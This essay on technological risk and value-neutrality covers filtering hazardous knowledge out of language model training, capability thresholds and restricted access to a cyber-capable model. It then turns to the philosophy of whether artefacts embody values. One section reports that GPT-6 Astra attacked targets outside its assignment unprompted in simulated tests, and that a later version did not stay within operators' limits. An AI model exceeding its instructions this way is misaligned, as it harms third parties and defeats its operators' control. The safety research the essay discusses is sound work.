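The worst possible accident can keep growing even when the accident rate is excellent. The deadliest accident in aviation took place in 1977, when two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife and 583 people died. A collision between two airliners of the 1950s could not have killed that many people, because they carried fewer. Since then the accident rate has fallen by a large factor, but the largest airliners have become larger. This matters little for aviation, because the world can survive any aviation accident and learn from it. But fixing the cause after each accident is useless for a technology whose first accident would be intolerable.

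The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is about technologies of that kind. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make civilisation's devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and among billions of people a few will want to cause destruction even if it would badly harm them too.

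In his main thought experiment, Bostrom supposes that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. In fact a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large industrial effort can produce, but nobody knew this before physicists worked it out. If sand, glass and an electric current had been enough, governments could hardly have banned the ingredients, and some people would have destroyed cities. Bostrom also describes other kinds of black ball, such as a weapon that gives a great advantage to whichever state strikes first, or an activity that is harmless when one person does it but ruinous when everyone does.

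The risk from such a capability depends heavily on how many people can use it. Suppose each person independently has a one in a million chance of using it for mass destruction in a given year. With a thousand people, the yearly chance that at least one does so is about 0.1 per cent. With ten million, it is more than 99.99 per cent, even though the technology and each person's chance of misusing it are the same.

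The hypothesis is difficult to test, and Bostrom does not claim to have proved it. Having drawn no black ball so far is weak evidence about the rest of the urn, just as a few decades without nuclear war are weak evidence about the yearly chance of one. Bostrom's "unless" makes the risk depend on social conditions as well as on the technology, much as von Neumann located the danger partly in a world divided into states. The hypothesis therefore supports the practical reading only as long as those conditions last. Changing them would also carry risks. Bostrom considers surveillance of everyone at all times as one way to stop individuals, but acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyrant. The world might avoid choosing between these risks if it were possible to remove the dangerous part of a capability before handing it out.

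### Removing dangerous knowledge from language models

Several groups have tried to cut the risk of language models while keeping their capability. A language model is a program that learns to continue text by processing an enormous collection of it, a stage called pretraining. What it learns is stored in its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the collection covers biology, a model may learn things that help a student and things that would help somebody make a weapon. The simplest remedy resembles Kletz's. Developers leave the dangerous text out of pretraining, so there is less for anyone to extract.

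In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and varied only the filter. The weaker filter works partly in two steps. A list of keywords picks out suspicious documents, and a small classifier then decides which to discard. The stronger filter skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more keywords, which came to 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. Running the filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing that training required.

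To measure the result they did not ask for weapons. They used a *biothreat proxy*, a set of questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. The original test turned out to be easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gave 46 per cent. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. In both formats guessing would give about 25 per cent. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page on which the research group published the models, lists the scores:

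| Test | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Biothreat proxy, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| Biothreat proxy, answers rated separately | 36.34% | 24.44% |
| General factual knowledge (MMLU) | 44.92% | 43.21% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% |

In the second row, the filter removed all the knowledge that the test could detect. In the first, it removed about two fifths of the model's margin over guessing, so the model either retained some knowledge or had learned to spot likely answers. The small loss on the general tests may be noise, because a model with a slightly weaker filter averaged 57.88 per cent, better than the unfiltered one. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on biology texts, the filter's effect lasted more than ten times as long as that of earlier safeguards, which developers had added after pretraining.

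Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data for a model whose size they give only as "medium". Its score on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They count this drop of 2.9 percentage points as a reduction of a third, because they measure from the 25 per cent that guessing would give. At the setting they chose, scores for prose, code, mathematics and natural science did not drop significantly. Stricter settings removed some of the model's ability in chemistry and biology, so filtering worked most cleanly at preserving subjects that have little to do with weapons.

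The classifier is the weak point in both studies. Chen and colleagues found that the method that best sorted artificial examples failed on real training data, where adding it as a second check slightly raised the harmful score. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but that only 44 per cent of what it flags is hazardous and the rest is ordinary biology. Missed documents also matter, because larger models learn more from each example and may need only a few.

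One remedy is to filter smaller pieces of the training data. A long and useful article may contain a single dangerous paragraph, and a filter for whole documents has to keep or discard the entire article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to hold much knowledge of weapons, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. Token filtering made the largest models as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their performance fell slightly in biology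 and not noticeably in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, although Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models if these learn from the few examples that slip through.

Token filtering still gives every user the same model, without the filtered knowledge. A vaccine laboratory has good reasons to ask about viruses, and the biothreat proxy includes questions on viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy. Part of the drop in the "dangerous" score is therefore a loss of useful knowledge that the general tests do not measure. A developer could train one model for laboratories and another for the public, but training a large model is expensive, and each combination of subjects would need its own model.

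In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get models with every combination of sensitive subjects from one training run. They add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology paper, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared core. An operator can later switch the module off for the public and leave it on for the laboratory. They tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. At 800 million parameters, the model came close to separately filtered models in both the capabilities it kept and those it lost, at about a fifth of the training cost.

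The method did better than filtering when only half of the training data had labels. Roland and colleagues found that, on the subjects it should have lacked, the model was as skilled as one given 60 per cent of the ordinary training when they used modules, and 85 per cent when they used filtering. The 60 per cent figure is this high partly because much of the skill involved in predicting a sentence about viruses is knowledge of English. The gap between kept and removed subjects widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues used a related method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters, which then needed about 6 per cent more computing to reach the same level in everything else.

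None of these methods is a complete safeguard, because they remove knowledge better than the ability to use it, and a determined person with enough resources can recover part of what is missing. The models tested are also far from the frontier, and O'Brien and colleagues say theirs cannot compete even with other open models of similar size. In 2024, Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, almost 60 times as many as the largest filtered model here, and trained on about 27 times as much text. Several leading developers say they filter their training data, but when O'Brien and colleagues looked, none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

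The studies indicate which dangers are likely to be separable. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents. It has worked less well for general tendencies such as abusive language, and some models trained on less abusive text were easier to prompt into producing it. Roland and colleagues add that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a desired one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. Knowledge of how a particular virus spreads is fairly separate, but the ability to find flaws in software may not be, since programmers have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

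### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that much of the effort to prevent misuse by changing the model is misplaced. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published by AI as Normal Technology and summarised in March 2024 by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, they compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse with trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. One example is the phishing email, which tricks people into giving away a password. Its text may be identical to that of an honest email from a bank. The link at the bottom and the sender's intention make it a fraud, and the model that drafts the text has no information about either. A model that refused to write any email of this sort would be useless to banks. They conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, for example in the software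 that checks links and filters mail.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, this includes road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced AI models instead typically examines dangers that are not tied to one application, such as a model's ability to produce instructions for a bomb.

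In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but not their general conclusion. He argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that choosing among them takes care in each case. This is more convincing as a general position, because not all dangers resemble the phishing example, in which the harmful email and the honest one need the same skill and nobody can remove one without the other. A model that has never learned a certain fact about a virus cannot pass it on, whatever the context. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a person might find the fact elsewhere, so even when the model itself lacks a capability, how much that reduces the risk depends on the world outside the model.

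Developers nevertheless use capability as a proxy for risk. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to apply stronger safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues cite Anthropic, which applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain such weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry on similar grounds, though neither company had shown that harm was likely.

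Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test what a model can do before releasing it, whereas estimating risk also requires judging who will want to misuse the model, what else they lack, and who might stop them. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use this to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. Without the first step, a threshold can be too strict for a model that only ten trusted people will use and too lax for one that anyone can download. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a capability threshold measures something close to the hazard and leaves out the safeguards, so it is reasonable to use it as a warning but not as a measurement of risk.

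### Restricting access instead of removing the capability

OpenAI kept the cyberattack capability of GPT-6 Astra but restricted who could use it. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named the model as its first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company's 2025 framework reserved this level for models that could, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. When OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, the public version refused advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full functions. OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

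This reduces the number of people who could misuse the capability without weakening it. That is a sensible choice if finding flaws and repairing them are as hard to separate as they appear to be, because the people who defend important systems can still use the model. But a small hospital whose only technician is not among the testers gets less help with its defences. The arrangement also protects people only as long as users can't get around the refusals, the company picks its testers well, and no competitor offers the same functions to everybody.

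Restricting access does not prevent harm that no user intends. On 28 September The Next Web reported tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a fully simulated environment, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. The more capable model exceeded its instructions more often, though one comparison between two models cannot establish a general rule, and a strong model need not behave this way. A trusted tester would face that risk as much as a criminal would. The same week Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its operators'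 limits, and choosing customers more carefully would not have corrected that.

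## Are technologies value-neutral?

Choosing who may use a technology, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, makes most sense if anything bad about the technology comes from its users. People who believe this often accept the value-neutrality thesis, the view that only the uses of an artefact are good or bad. Many engineers take it for granted. The philosophers who reject it have conflicting reasons, and which reason we accept affects what we can ask of a designer.

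Almost nobody holds the extreme version of neutrality, that a technology makes no difference to the morality of what people do with it. *Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) repeats a counterexample by Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn, in which a terrorist who wants to kill ten million people presses a button on a suitcase. They die if the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, but nobody dies if it is empty. The terrorist is equally wicked either way, but he is a mass murderer only if the bomb is there. A sensible defender of neutrality therefore grants that artefacts affect what happens, and so how people should judge an action, but denies that the artefact itself contains a value.

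### Pitt's challenge

Joseph Pitt defended this position in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. An artefact contains a value in more than a trivial sense only if people can identify that value empirically from the artefact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

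Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. He supports the second premise by challenging critics to point to the value in the blueprint of a road bridge. A critic might point to the number for the clearance under the bridge, but the blueprint has many numbers, including the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on the paper marks one of them as a value and the rest as measurements. Pitt also asks "How much do they weigh?" of any values in the finished bridge, where an inspector finds only brick, stone and pavement.

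He adds that people see the same object differently. The president of his university may see its football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career, so it is unclear whose values the stadium would contain. An artefact can also fail to serve its builder's purpose. If someone built low bridges to keep buses off a road, manufacturers might respond by selling lower buses.

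Pitt includes the word "trivial" in the conclusion because every decision reflects somebody's values, including an engineer's decision about how much evidence of safety is enough. He thinks that if this is all critics mean, their point applies to decisions in general and isn't specific to technology.

The argument is strongest as a point about explanation. Suppose a historian knows how high a bridge is, what its builder wanted, and which vehicles cannot pass. These facts seem to fully explain who reaches the other side. Adding that the bridge contains a value appears to explain nothing more, and it may distract from the builder.

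### Can anyone find a value in an artefact?

Miller rejects both premises. Against the first, he argues that Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. He gives the example of a blind woman who loves archery but cannot recognise that a particular archer is excellent. He adds that values in technology often have most effect when nobody notices them. A law that kept black people off a beach would probably have met opposition, whereas a low bridge attracts little attention. Miller also rejects Pitt's definition, arguing that a value need not motivate action. Someone may value the beauty of mathematics, for example, without wanting to do any mathematics. Miller would count as a value anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether an object can contain one.

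Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, also thinks that Pitt is wrong, but finds these replies unsuccessful. Pitt requires only that somebody could identify the value. The blind woman might judge the archer by how he talks about archery or how long he takes to shoot, and a careful investigator can find a value that is hard to notice. To refute the premise, Miller would need a value that nobody could identify, and he doesn't offer one. Heyndels seems right. Granting the premise also does little harm to the critics' case, because designers and regulators couldn't use a value that nobody could ever detect.

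The second premise matters more. Miller says that people can sometimes read values in design documents. For example, the designers of a computer game for teaching girls to program wrote down autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. More often, an investigator has to ask why an artefact has a certain feature. Some park benches have high bars between the seats. Nobody needs the bars to sit, but they make it impossible to lie down, so they are probably there to stop homeless people from sleeping on the benches. Miller accepts that this is reasoning rather than simple observation, but answers that scientists reason in the same way. Without a theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would have been little more than a report that drops of water behave oddly near charged plates.

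In the stadium example, Miller compares values to money. A piece of paper is a five-dollar note only because people treat it as one, but it remains a five-dollar note even if one person disagrees. The physical object also limits how people can interpret it, so nobody would mistake a dozen shabby benches beside a field for a monument to the university's prestige.

He then offers what he calls the Values-Principle. An artefact embodies a value if all of these conditions hold:

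- it has a function that is value-laden;
- it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively;
- there is no other reasonable justification for those features.

A danger sign that reflects headlights meets all three, since it protects drivers, has to reflect light to do so at night, and has no other reason to be reflective. Miller intends the principle as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. It doesn't cover early colour film, which had a good purpose but captured light skin much better than dark skin. Photo laboratories also calibrated their colours with a picture of a white woman. Miller still thinks this case reveals a judgement by the manufacturers about whose photographs mattered.

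Heyndels believes that a defender of neutrality could accept most of this and still say that the material itself is neutral, whatever people express with it. He thinks Pitt goes wrong by assuming that an artefact is merely a physical object. A physicist can state a hammer's mass and shape, but cannot say in terms of physics that it is a bad hammer. Unlike a stone, a hammer can malfunction, because it is for something. Researchers can discover functions empirically. Biologists found out that the heart pumps blood, and historians find out what builders intended. Since a function can be cruel or kind, discovering what an artefact is for can be a way of discovering its value.

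Pitt could reply that a historian learns the builder's purpose from letters and interviews, not from the concrete. That is often true, and it shows that the two sides disagree about what counts as a property of an object. A function is a relation between an object and people. Artefacts can contain values if such relations count among an object's properties, but not if the only properties that count are those that would remain if all the people disappeared. Miller himself says that a gun floating in outer space, with nobody to use or fear it, is neutral. The two sides are partly describing the same facts in different words. The critics' wording is more natural, since a banknote's worth also depends entirely on people and nobody concludes that it is worthless.

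Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that values last unusually long once they are built into a thing. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to people in wheelchairs, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it. In 2016 the US government still relied on 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks to control its nuclear weapons. Miller also cites a failed attempt to replace a motorway through Maastricht with a tunnel. The city did get its tunnel in 2016, so difficult changes are sometimes possible. Laws can last a long time too, and the American constitution is older than almost every American bridge. But Miller's point does meet part of the challenge about explanation. Through the thing he built, a builder's preferences may still affect who can travel where long after he has died and public opinion has changed. Undoing his choice then requires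 paying for construction work as well as persuading people.

### The Long Island bridges

The most famous example comes from Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), which discusses Robert Moses, the official who built many of New York's roads and parks from the 1920s onwards. On Long Island, Moses built parkways, landscaped roads for private cars. Some of the bridges over them had a clearance of only nine feet, too low for twelve-foot buses. White families with cars could drive to Jones Beach, the seaside park Moses had created, but poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, could not get there by those roads. Winner took his evidence of Moses's motive from Robert Caro's biography of him. In *The whale and the reactor*, Winner (2020) recalls that many social scientists dismissed his question as absurd because they thought politics was about things like classes,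 parties and elections.

If the story is accurate, the bridges satisfy the Values-Principle, because their low clearance serves the value-laden function of keeping black people away from a beach, and nothing else justifies building them so low.

In 1999 two articles challenged Winner's story about the Long Island bridges. Heyndels notes that Bernward Joerges disputed the evidence Winner took from Caro. He also pointed out that buses and lorries were already banned from parkways, on Long Island as elsewhere, so the bridges blocked only vehicles that weren't allowed there anyway. Higher bridges would have cost more, and there were other roads to the coast. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper observed that buses did run to Jones Beach, and they treated the story as a kind of urban legend.

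Some evidence supports Winner, however. One of Moses's aides told Caro that Moses expected somebody to change the rules one day, and knew that changing a bridge would be much harder. If the aide remembered correctly, the low bridges may have had a purpose even though buses were banned. In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella compared clearances and found that the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway averaged about nine feet, against slightly more than ten feet on two similar parkways north of the city. This suggests that Moses did build unusually low. But a twelve-foot bus would not have fitted under the bridges on any of these roads.

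Heyndels argues that critics of neutrality don't strictly need the story about a bridge built for racial segregation to be true. The neutrality thesis is that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so an imaginary bridge of this kind would refute it as well as a real one. This argument works only for someone who agrees that a builder's purpose can put a value into a bridge, which Pitt denies. More historical research would therefore not settle the philosophical dispute.

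The history does affect how useful Miller's principle is. If saving money was a reasonable justification for low bridges, the third condition fails, and the principle yields no conclusion even if Moses was a racist who welcomed the result. An intelligent segregationist would choose a design that could be justified on other grounds. The principle therefore works best when designers are careless or open about their motives. In other cases, investigators have to establish the motive from documents and witnesses.

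### Five accounts and two identical benches

Philosophers who agree that artefacts can carry values disagree about how. Two towns, for example, might commission identical benches with bars between the seats. Northtown wants the bars to stop homeless people from sleeping on the benches, while Southtown wants them to give older people something to push against when they stand up.

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes hold that an artefact embodies a value if somebody designed it for that value and its designed features can contribute to that value under suitable conditions. They give the example of sea dikes, which people build to prevent flooding, a purpose that can hardly be separated from the value of safety. A kitchen knife's function, by contrast, is to cut, which can serve either health or murder. Tollon explains that a design can embody a value on this account without realising it in practice,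 as when a sound dike fails because nobody maintains it. The account also implies that Northtown's bench embodies exclusion and Southtown's embodies care for older people, although the two benches are physically the same.

Michael Klenk raises several objections to van de Poel and Kroes's account, and Tollon endorses them. A designer's intentions are hard to discover from the object, and it is unclear whose intentions count when a manufacturer copies somebody else's product for a new purpose. Most importantly, nobody can change an artefact's history. Suppose that Northtown elects a new council, which opens a large shelter and keeps the benches only because older residents like the bars. The benches would still embody exclusion on this account, as long as they could still contribute to exclusion.

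Klenk proposes looking instead at affordances, the actions that an artefact makes possible or more likely for a given user in given circumstances. An artefact has a positive value if there is reason to welcome what it enables, and a negative one if there is reason to oppose it. The designers' intentions no longer matter, so both towns' benches carry the same values. They help people stand up and deprive others of a place to lie down. This second effect fits the account a little awkwardly, because the bars are objectionable for an action they prevent, not one they enable. Klenk could handle this by comparing the bench with an ordinary one.

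A more serious difficulty is that objects have too many affordances. A determined person could kill somebody with a spoon. Klenk responds by considering what normal people can do with an object in normal circumstances, though he admits that nobody is likely to define "normal" strictly. Tollon adds that affordances vary in meaning and in force. Two people may both see that a forest path can be walked, but for one of them it is also the way home. Force is how strongly an artefact's design encourages an action. Tollon thinks an AK-47 rifle invites lethal violence more strongly than a handgun does. But murderers in the United States use handguns far more often than rifles, partly because handguns are easier to carry and hide. Which weapon is worse therefore depends on how many people carry it and where, as well as how deadly it is.

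David Morrow starts from what things cost. As John Danaher explains in an essay for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Morrow takes neutrality to mean that a new technology can have bad consequences only if its users have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance. He argues that this is false:

1. People tend to choose the option with the best balance of benefits over costs.
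2. Technologies make some options cheaper, in money, time or effort.
3. Some of these options are harmless when one person takes them but harmful when many do, or tempting now but worse in the long run.
4. Therefore a technology can lead decent and informed people to cause harm that they would not otherwise have caused.

Morrow illustrates the second step with a woman who lives three hours from New York and wants to see a musical. With a three-hour show, the trip takes nine hours, so she goes to her local theatre. A new train takes one hour each way, which cuts the trip to five hours, and she may now prefer Broadway even though her tastes haven't changed.

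Overfishing illustrates the third step. Suppose the fish in a bay can replace 200 tonnes a year. Ten boats with simple lines can catch at most 10 tonnes each, so the stock is safe however greedy the owners are. If each owner, still trying to earn a living, buys a trawler that can catch 50 tonnes, the total may reach 500 tonnes, and the fish will disappear unless the owners agree to limit their catch.

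The benches could work the same way. If bars are cheap, each town can buy them just to keep seats free for tired shoppers. If only one town does this, a homeless person can go to the next, but if every town does, that person has nowhere left to go. On Morrow's test, Southtown's well-meant benches are better evidence against neutrality than Northtown's, because any harm Northtown does can be blamed on its council's wish to exclude people.

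Danaher agrees that technology has these effects but doubts that the people involved are always blameless. A fisherman who understands the problem and still overfishes deserves some criticism. Danaher also notes that technology can make good behaviour easier, for example by helping people check who is breaking a fishing quota. Pitt can accept Morrow's whole argument and still call technology value-neutral, because it is an ordinary fact about an artefact that it makes some actions easier, and the people who respond to that fact supply the values. Morrow refutes the idea that only bad or ignorant people do harm with technology, but he does not show that the trawler itself contains a value.

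Heyndels holds that both intended and unintended functions can count towards the value an artefact embodies. He agrees with van de Poel and Kroes about most of their examples, but he also considers what later users intend. Alfred Nobel probably didn't mean dynamite for killing people, and if most people had come to use it for that, the value it embodied could have changed. Northtown's new council could therefore change the value of its benches without altering them. An artefact can also conflict with fairness without anyone intending it, by contributing to a harmful social inequality. Heyndels's example, taken from Miller, is a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. On this view, Southtown's benches embody care for older people, but they may also be unfair, depending on whether they help to shut homeless people out. Researchers could investigate this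 by counting how many people lose a place to sleep and checking whether the town has enough shelter beds.

Heyndels's account needs some way of telling important contributions from negligible ones, because almost everything contributes to something. Heyndels himself remarks that a water bottle on a desk makes some contribution to the global economy. Similarly, a bench that keeps one person awake for one night would contribute slightly to inequality, and so would the factory that made it and the lorry that delivered it.

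Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks that technologies mediate between people and the world, changing how each appears to the other. Someone who picks up a gun becomes a potential gunman, and the person opposite becomes a potential victim. When a shooting follows, Verbeek attributes the action to the person and the gun together, without denying that the person is responsible. Miller objects that people experience the same technology differently. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years as a non-combat soldier, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that he would eventually fire it if he kept carrying it. Likewise, a shopper may never notice the bars on the benches, while a homeless woman sees at once that she is unwelcome. Verbeek could say that both reactions are real effects of the bench,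 but a council that wants a single verdict still has to decide how much weight to give each.

| Account | Northtown's bench, to stop people sleeping | Southtown's identical bench, to help older people stand |
|---|---|---|
| Designed function (van de Poel and Kroes) | Embodies exclusion | Embodies care for older people |
| Affordances (Klenk, Tollon) | Good for standing up, bad for anyone who needs to lie down | The same |
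| Changed costs (Morrow) | Weak evidence against neutrality, because the harm comes from a bad wish | Stronger evidence, if decent and informed choices lead to harm |
| Intended and unintended functions (Heyndels) | Embodies exclusion, though later use could change this | Embodies care, but is unfair if it helps to shut people out |
| Mediation (Verbeek) | Goes unnoticed by some and feels hostile to others | The same |

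These accounts conflict over whether identical objects can have different values, but much of the conflict disappears if the accounts answer different questions. Deciding whether to blame Northtown's first council requires knowing what it intended. Those intentions are mostly irrelevant to deciding whether to remove the bars next year, which requires knowing what the bars do to people now. Klenk's and Heyndels's accounts are more useful for the decision about removal than van de Poel and Kroes's.

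### Technologies that need a certain kind of society

All five accounts concentrate on single artefacts. In *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue that philosophers analysing the politics of technology have focused too narrowly on separate objects and their immediate social effects. Their essay opens *Arrangements of Power* (Fox and Cressman, 2026), a collection on Winner's influence whose contributors return to parts of his work that his bridge example has overshadowed.

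Winner described two ways a technology can be political. People can use it to settle a political matter, as Moses supposedly did, or it can require or strongly favour particular social arrangements. His example of the second was the atomic bomb, which he thought no society could keep safely without a strict chain of command, whatever its politics. *Artificial Intentions* (Keymolen and van der Haak, 2026) applies this idea to governments that use AI. AI systems need data, expertise and computing infrastructure, so governments form partnerships with private companies, which can gain power over public services as a result. This could happen even if every official had good intentions and every decision by the software were fair.

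The claim that a technology requires a certain social arrangement is easier to test than the claim that it contains a value, because running the technology successfully under a different arrangement would disprove the requirement. For example, a government that trained its own engineers and built its own data centres would disprove the claim that AI requires governments to rely on private companies, but not the weaker claim that AI tends to draw governments towards them. Pitt could accept either claim, since a thing can require certain conditions without containing a value, as an orchid requires warmth and moisture. But someone deciding whether to adopt a technology would want to know what else it will require, whether or not they call this a value.

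### Machines that represent values

Torben Swoboda and Lode Lauwaert argue in "Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?" (2024) that software that chooses among actions is a better counterexample to neutrality than a bridge or a bench, because a programmer can include a representation of a moral value in the model that guides its choices. They discuss experiments in which an agent plays text-based adventure games, reading a description of each scene and choosing what to do. In one approach, the "artificial conscience", a separate component estimates whether an action is morally wrong, and the agent becomes less likely to choose actions judged wrong. Agents with this component took fewer immoral actions than agents without it.

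This directly answers Pitt's challenge to point to the value. Someone can find the component that rates the actions, switch it off, and observe that the agent behaves worse. Nobody can do the same with the number for a bridge's clearance. The component also ranks states of affairs, so it meets Miller's definition of a value.

Pitt could still say that the component contains only numbers, and that the people who chose them do the endorsing. His definition requires somebody's endorsement, and a program that lowers a score may not endorse anything. But the ratings guide what the agent does, and Pitt thought guiding action was a large part of what values were for. If he insists on endorsement as well, he has to explain what it involves beyond ranking outcomes and acting on the ranking. He might answer that it involves consciousness, but he would then need to explain why a value requires that.

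Danaher expected neutrality to lose its appeal if technology ever acquired preferences of its own. Writing in 2017, he thought this had almost happened. The simulated attacks that GPT-6 Astra made without instructions show that software can now do something harmful that its user didn't ask for, which makes it harder to trace every bad effect to what a user wanted. They don't show that the model had a preference for attacking, since it might have attacked by mistake while pursuing its assignment.

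### How neutrality relates to risk

Whether a technology contains values and whether its risk is inseparable from its capability are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible. A uranium centrifuge may be value-neutral, although nobody can separate its use for reactor fuel from its use for bombs. A flammable cleaning fluid may also be neutral, but a manufacturer can replace it with one that doesn't burn. A reflective danger sign is value-laden on almost every account except Pitt's, and it is about as harmless as an artefact can be. A sea dike embodies the value of safety more clearly than almost anything else does, but it isn't necessarily safe, because it can burst.

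When an artefact's value-laden function is itself a harm, showing that it embodies a bad value also shows that it cannot do its job safely. Northtown's bars, for example, work by leaving homeless people nowhere to lie down. Because that harm is their purpose, nobody could remove it and keep the bars effective. Southtown, by contrast, could have avoided this harm by putting armrests only at the ends of its benches, where they would still help people to stand.

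Klenk's account also brings values close to hazards, because enabling people to kill counts both as something bad about an artefact and as a possible source of harm. It is still unclear whether someone could remove that affordance and keep the others. A target shooter could manage with a much less deadly air rifle, but a soldier could not.

### What designers and users are responsible for

Oberdiek (1990) points out in *Technology* that two opposite views both excuse engineers. If technology develops by its own laws regardless of what anyone wants, engineers cannot change the outcome. If technology is neutral, only its users are to blame. Miller illustrates the second excuse with Eric Katz's work on the Nazi death camps. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself as concerned with technical matters, not politics. He later admitted exploiting technicians' belief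 that their work was morally neutral. The engineers who designed the camps' furnaces added extra chambers to burn bodies faster, and made no provision for keeping each person's ashes separate.

Miller argues that rejecting neutrality gives engineers a stronger reason to refuse work on projects such as death camps. If a death camp were neutral, he says, it would have good uses as well as bad ones, and an engineer would have to weigh them. If it embodies evil, the engineer should refuse whatever the circumstances. This argument is less convincing than the rest of his case. Pitt's thesis is about where values are, and it doesn't imply that every object has good uses that deserve weight. An engineer who believes that furnaces are neutral but knows that the client intends to murder people already has sufficient reason to refuse.

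Designing and selling are also human actions, so someone who thinks technologies are neutral can still hold designers responsible for harm they should have foreseen. Rejecting neutrality mainly adds a set of questions to ask before a product exists, while it is still easy to change. These include what the product will make easier for an ordinary user, whom it will fail to serve (as the camera failed to follow a black man's face), and who will be unable to undo the choice in fifty years. Tollon accepts that this places a heavy burden on designers, who would have to consult widely about both intended and unintended effects. It would be unreasonable to blame them for every later use of a product, but a company that sells cameras can be expected to test them on people with dark skin.

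Pitt fears that people will use these arguments to excuse themselves by blaming their machines. Miller replies that claims of neutrality can also serve as excuses, since arms manufacturers defend themselves by saying that they only supply neutral tools. Heyndels holds that only people are responsible, and that talking about an artefact's values is a reminder of its makers' obligations. Blaming a designer need not reduce the user's blame, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. If a dealer sells a gun to a man who has just announced that he will shoot his neighbour, the dealer's guilt does not make the murderer less guilty.

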